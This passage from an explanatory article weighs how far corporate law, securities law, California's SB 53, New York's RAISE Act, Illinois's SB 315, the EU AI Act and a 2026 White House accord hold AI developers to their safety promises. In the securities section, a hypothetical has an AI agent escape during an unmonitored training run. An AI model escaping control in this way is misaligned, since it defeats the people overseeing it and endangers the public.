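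A person harmed by an AI model can't bring this kind of suit, because PBC directors don't owe this duty to the public. That person could sue the company for negligence or a defective product and might win damages. The lawsuit could make the company more careful, but it wouldn't give the victim any say in how the directors weigh the next safety review.

Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Anthropic itself could enforce its trustees' duties under the trust, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. They did not list the public, whose interests the trust is meant to protect, among those who could enforce it.

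### Suing a board that never asked

A different kind of shareholder suit could do more for safety reviews, and the 2% and $2 million thresholds don't apply to it. Shareholders can sue directors of a Delaware company for failing to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let such a suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety.

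Dangerous capabilities are arguably as central to an AI developer as clean factories are to an ice cream maker. A board that had never arranged to hear about them would be in legal trouble after a disaster, even at a company with no public benefit purpose. But a board that received regular reports and wrongly decided to go ahead would usually not be liable. This law can push a company to send findings to its directors, but it leaves the directors free to disregard them.

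SpaceX shareholders have less chance of using this approach, because they need a 3% holding to sue on the company's behalf.

### When a false safety claim misleads investors

Securities law lets investors sue if a company misled them about something important and they lost money as a result. Suppose a developer tells investors that it monitors every training run around the clock. An agent then escapes during a run nobody was watching, and the share price falls by 20%. People who bought shares because of that statement could have a good claim.

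Most investors who sue over misleading statements must prove that the company knew they were false or was reckless about their truth. But a company can be liable for a material error in the prospectus for a stock market listing even if the error was honest, provided that the investors can trace their shares to the offering. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also investigate and fine companies, but it doesn't vouch for what they publish. According to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, the SEC has not judged the document's "accuracy or adequacy".

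Anthropic's listing may already have prompted a safety disclosure. The company said in an amended prospectus, apparently without a separate announcement, that it had met its threshold for automated research. It didn't explain why it chose that document, but the risk of liability for leaving out important facts is a plausible reason.

However, securities law can discourage specific safety promises. Courts usually dismiss claims over vague statements such as "safety is our priority", because no reasonable investor relies on them. Specific promises are easier to enforce, so a company's lawyers may advise it to promise less. A company can also protect itself by honestly warning investors that it may release risky models, which leaves them no claim under securities law, however dangerous the model is.

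As a private company, OpenAI has fewer public disclosure duties, but it still can't lie to the people who buy its shares. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine possible conflicts of interest in Altman's business dealings before OpenAI goes public, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

### Rules for every developer

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers, whoever owns them, to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

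The developer writes the framework, so it largely decides what the state can enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Bonta's office said it was committed to enforcing California's laws but did not announce an investigation. No developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty under the law.

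OpenAI has since widened the gap, according to Not For Private Gain. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53, leaves out a promise in its older Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. The new document also largely covers models for outside users, while the older one also covers internal use. If the campaign reads the documents correctly, OpenAI could break that promise and still comply with SB 53. Bonta might then have to argue that the company had misled the public, as he does in his November lawsuit.

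OpenAI has asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. This counts in its favour, though it could have promised both in its own compliance document without waiting for a new law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028, which could show the public whether a company follows its own rules but can't do much if those rules are too weak.

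Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself, and order a developer to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may also hear about a large model before its training ends, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation. But most of the Act's duties concern models on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches that market. An American developer could probably finish training a model and use it only in its own laboratory without giving the Commission a chance to stop it.

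The White House accord of September 2026 covers companies' internal governance more directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. At Meta and xAI, which have no separate body that can enforce a review, the committee could give safety staff someone to approach besides the founder. But the accord is voluntary, nobody can sue to enforce it, and Zuckerberg and Musk control the votes that elect the directors on that committee.

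| Rule | Does it reach decisions before or during training? | What happens at or after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the developer's own framework does | Public reports, incident reports and fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only if the developer's own framework does | Similar disclosure from 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No permission needed to train | Disclosure, with outside audits from 2028 |
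| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission for the largest models | The Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU |
| White House accord | Only as far as each company chooses | Outside auditor, with no legal penalty |

None of these rules requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before starting a training run. The state laws may not last in their present form. Bonta's office says he has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. If a later attempt succeeds, California law could stop requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. The ordinary laws against fraud and nuisance might survive, depending on how Congress worded the ban.
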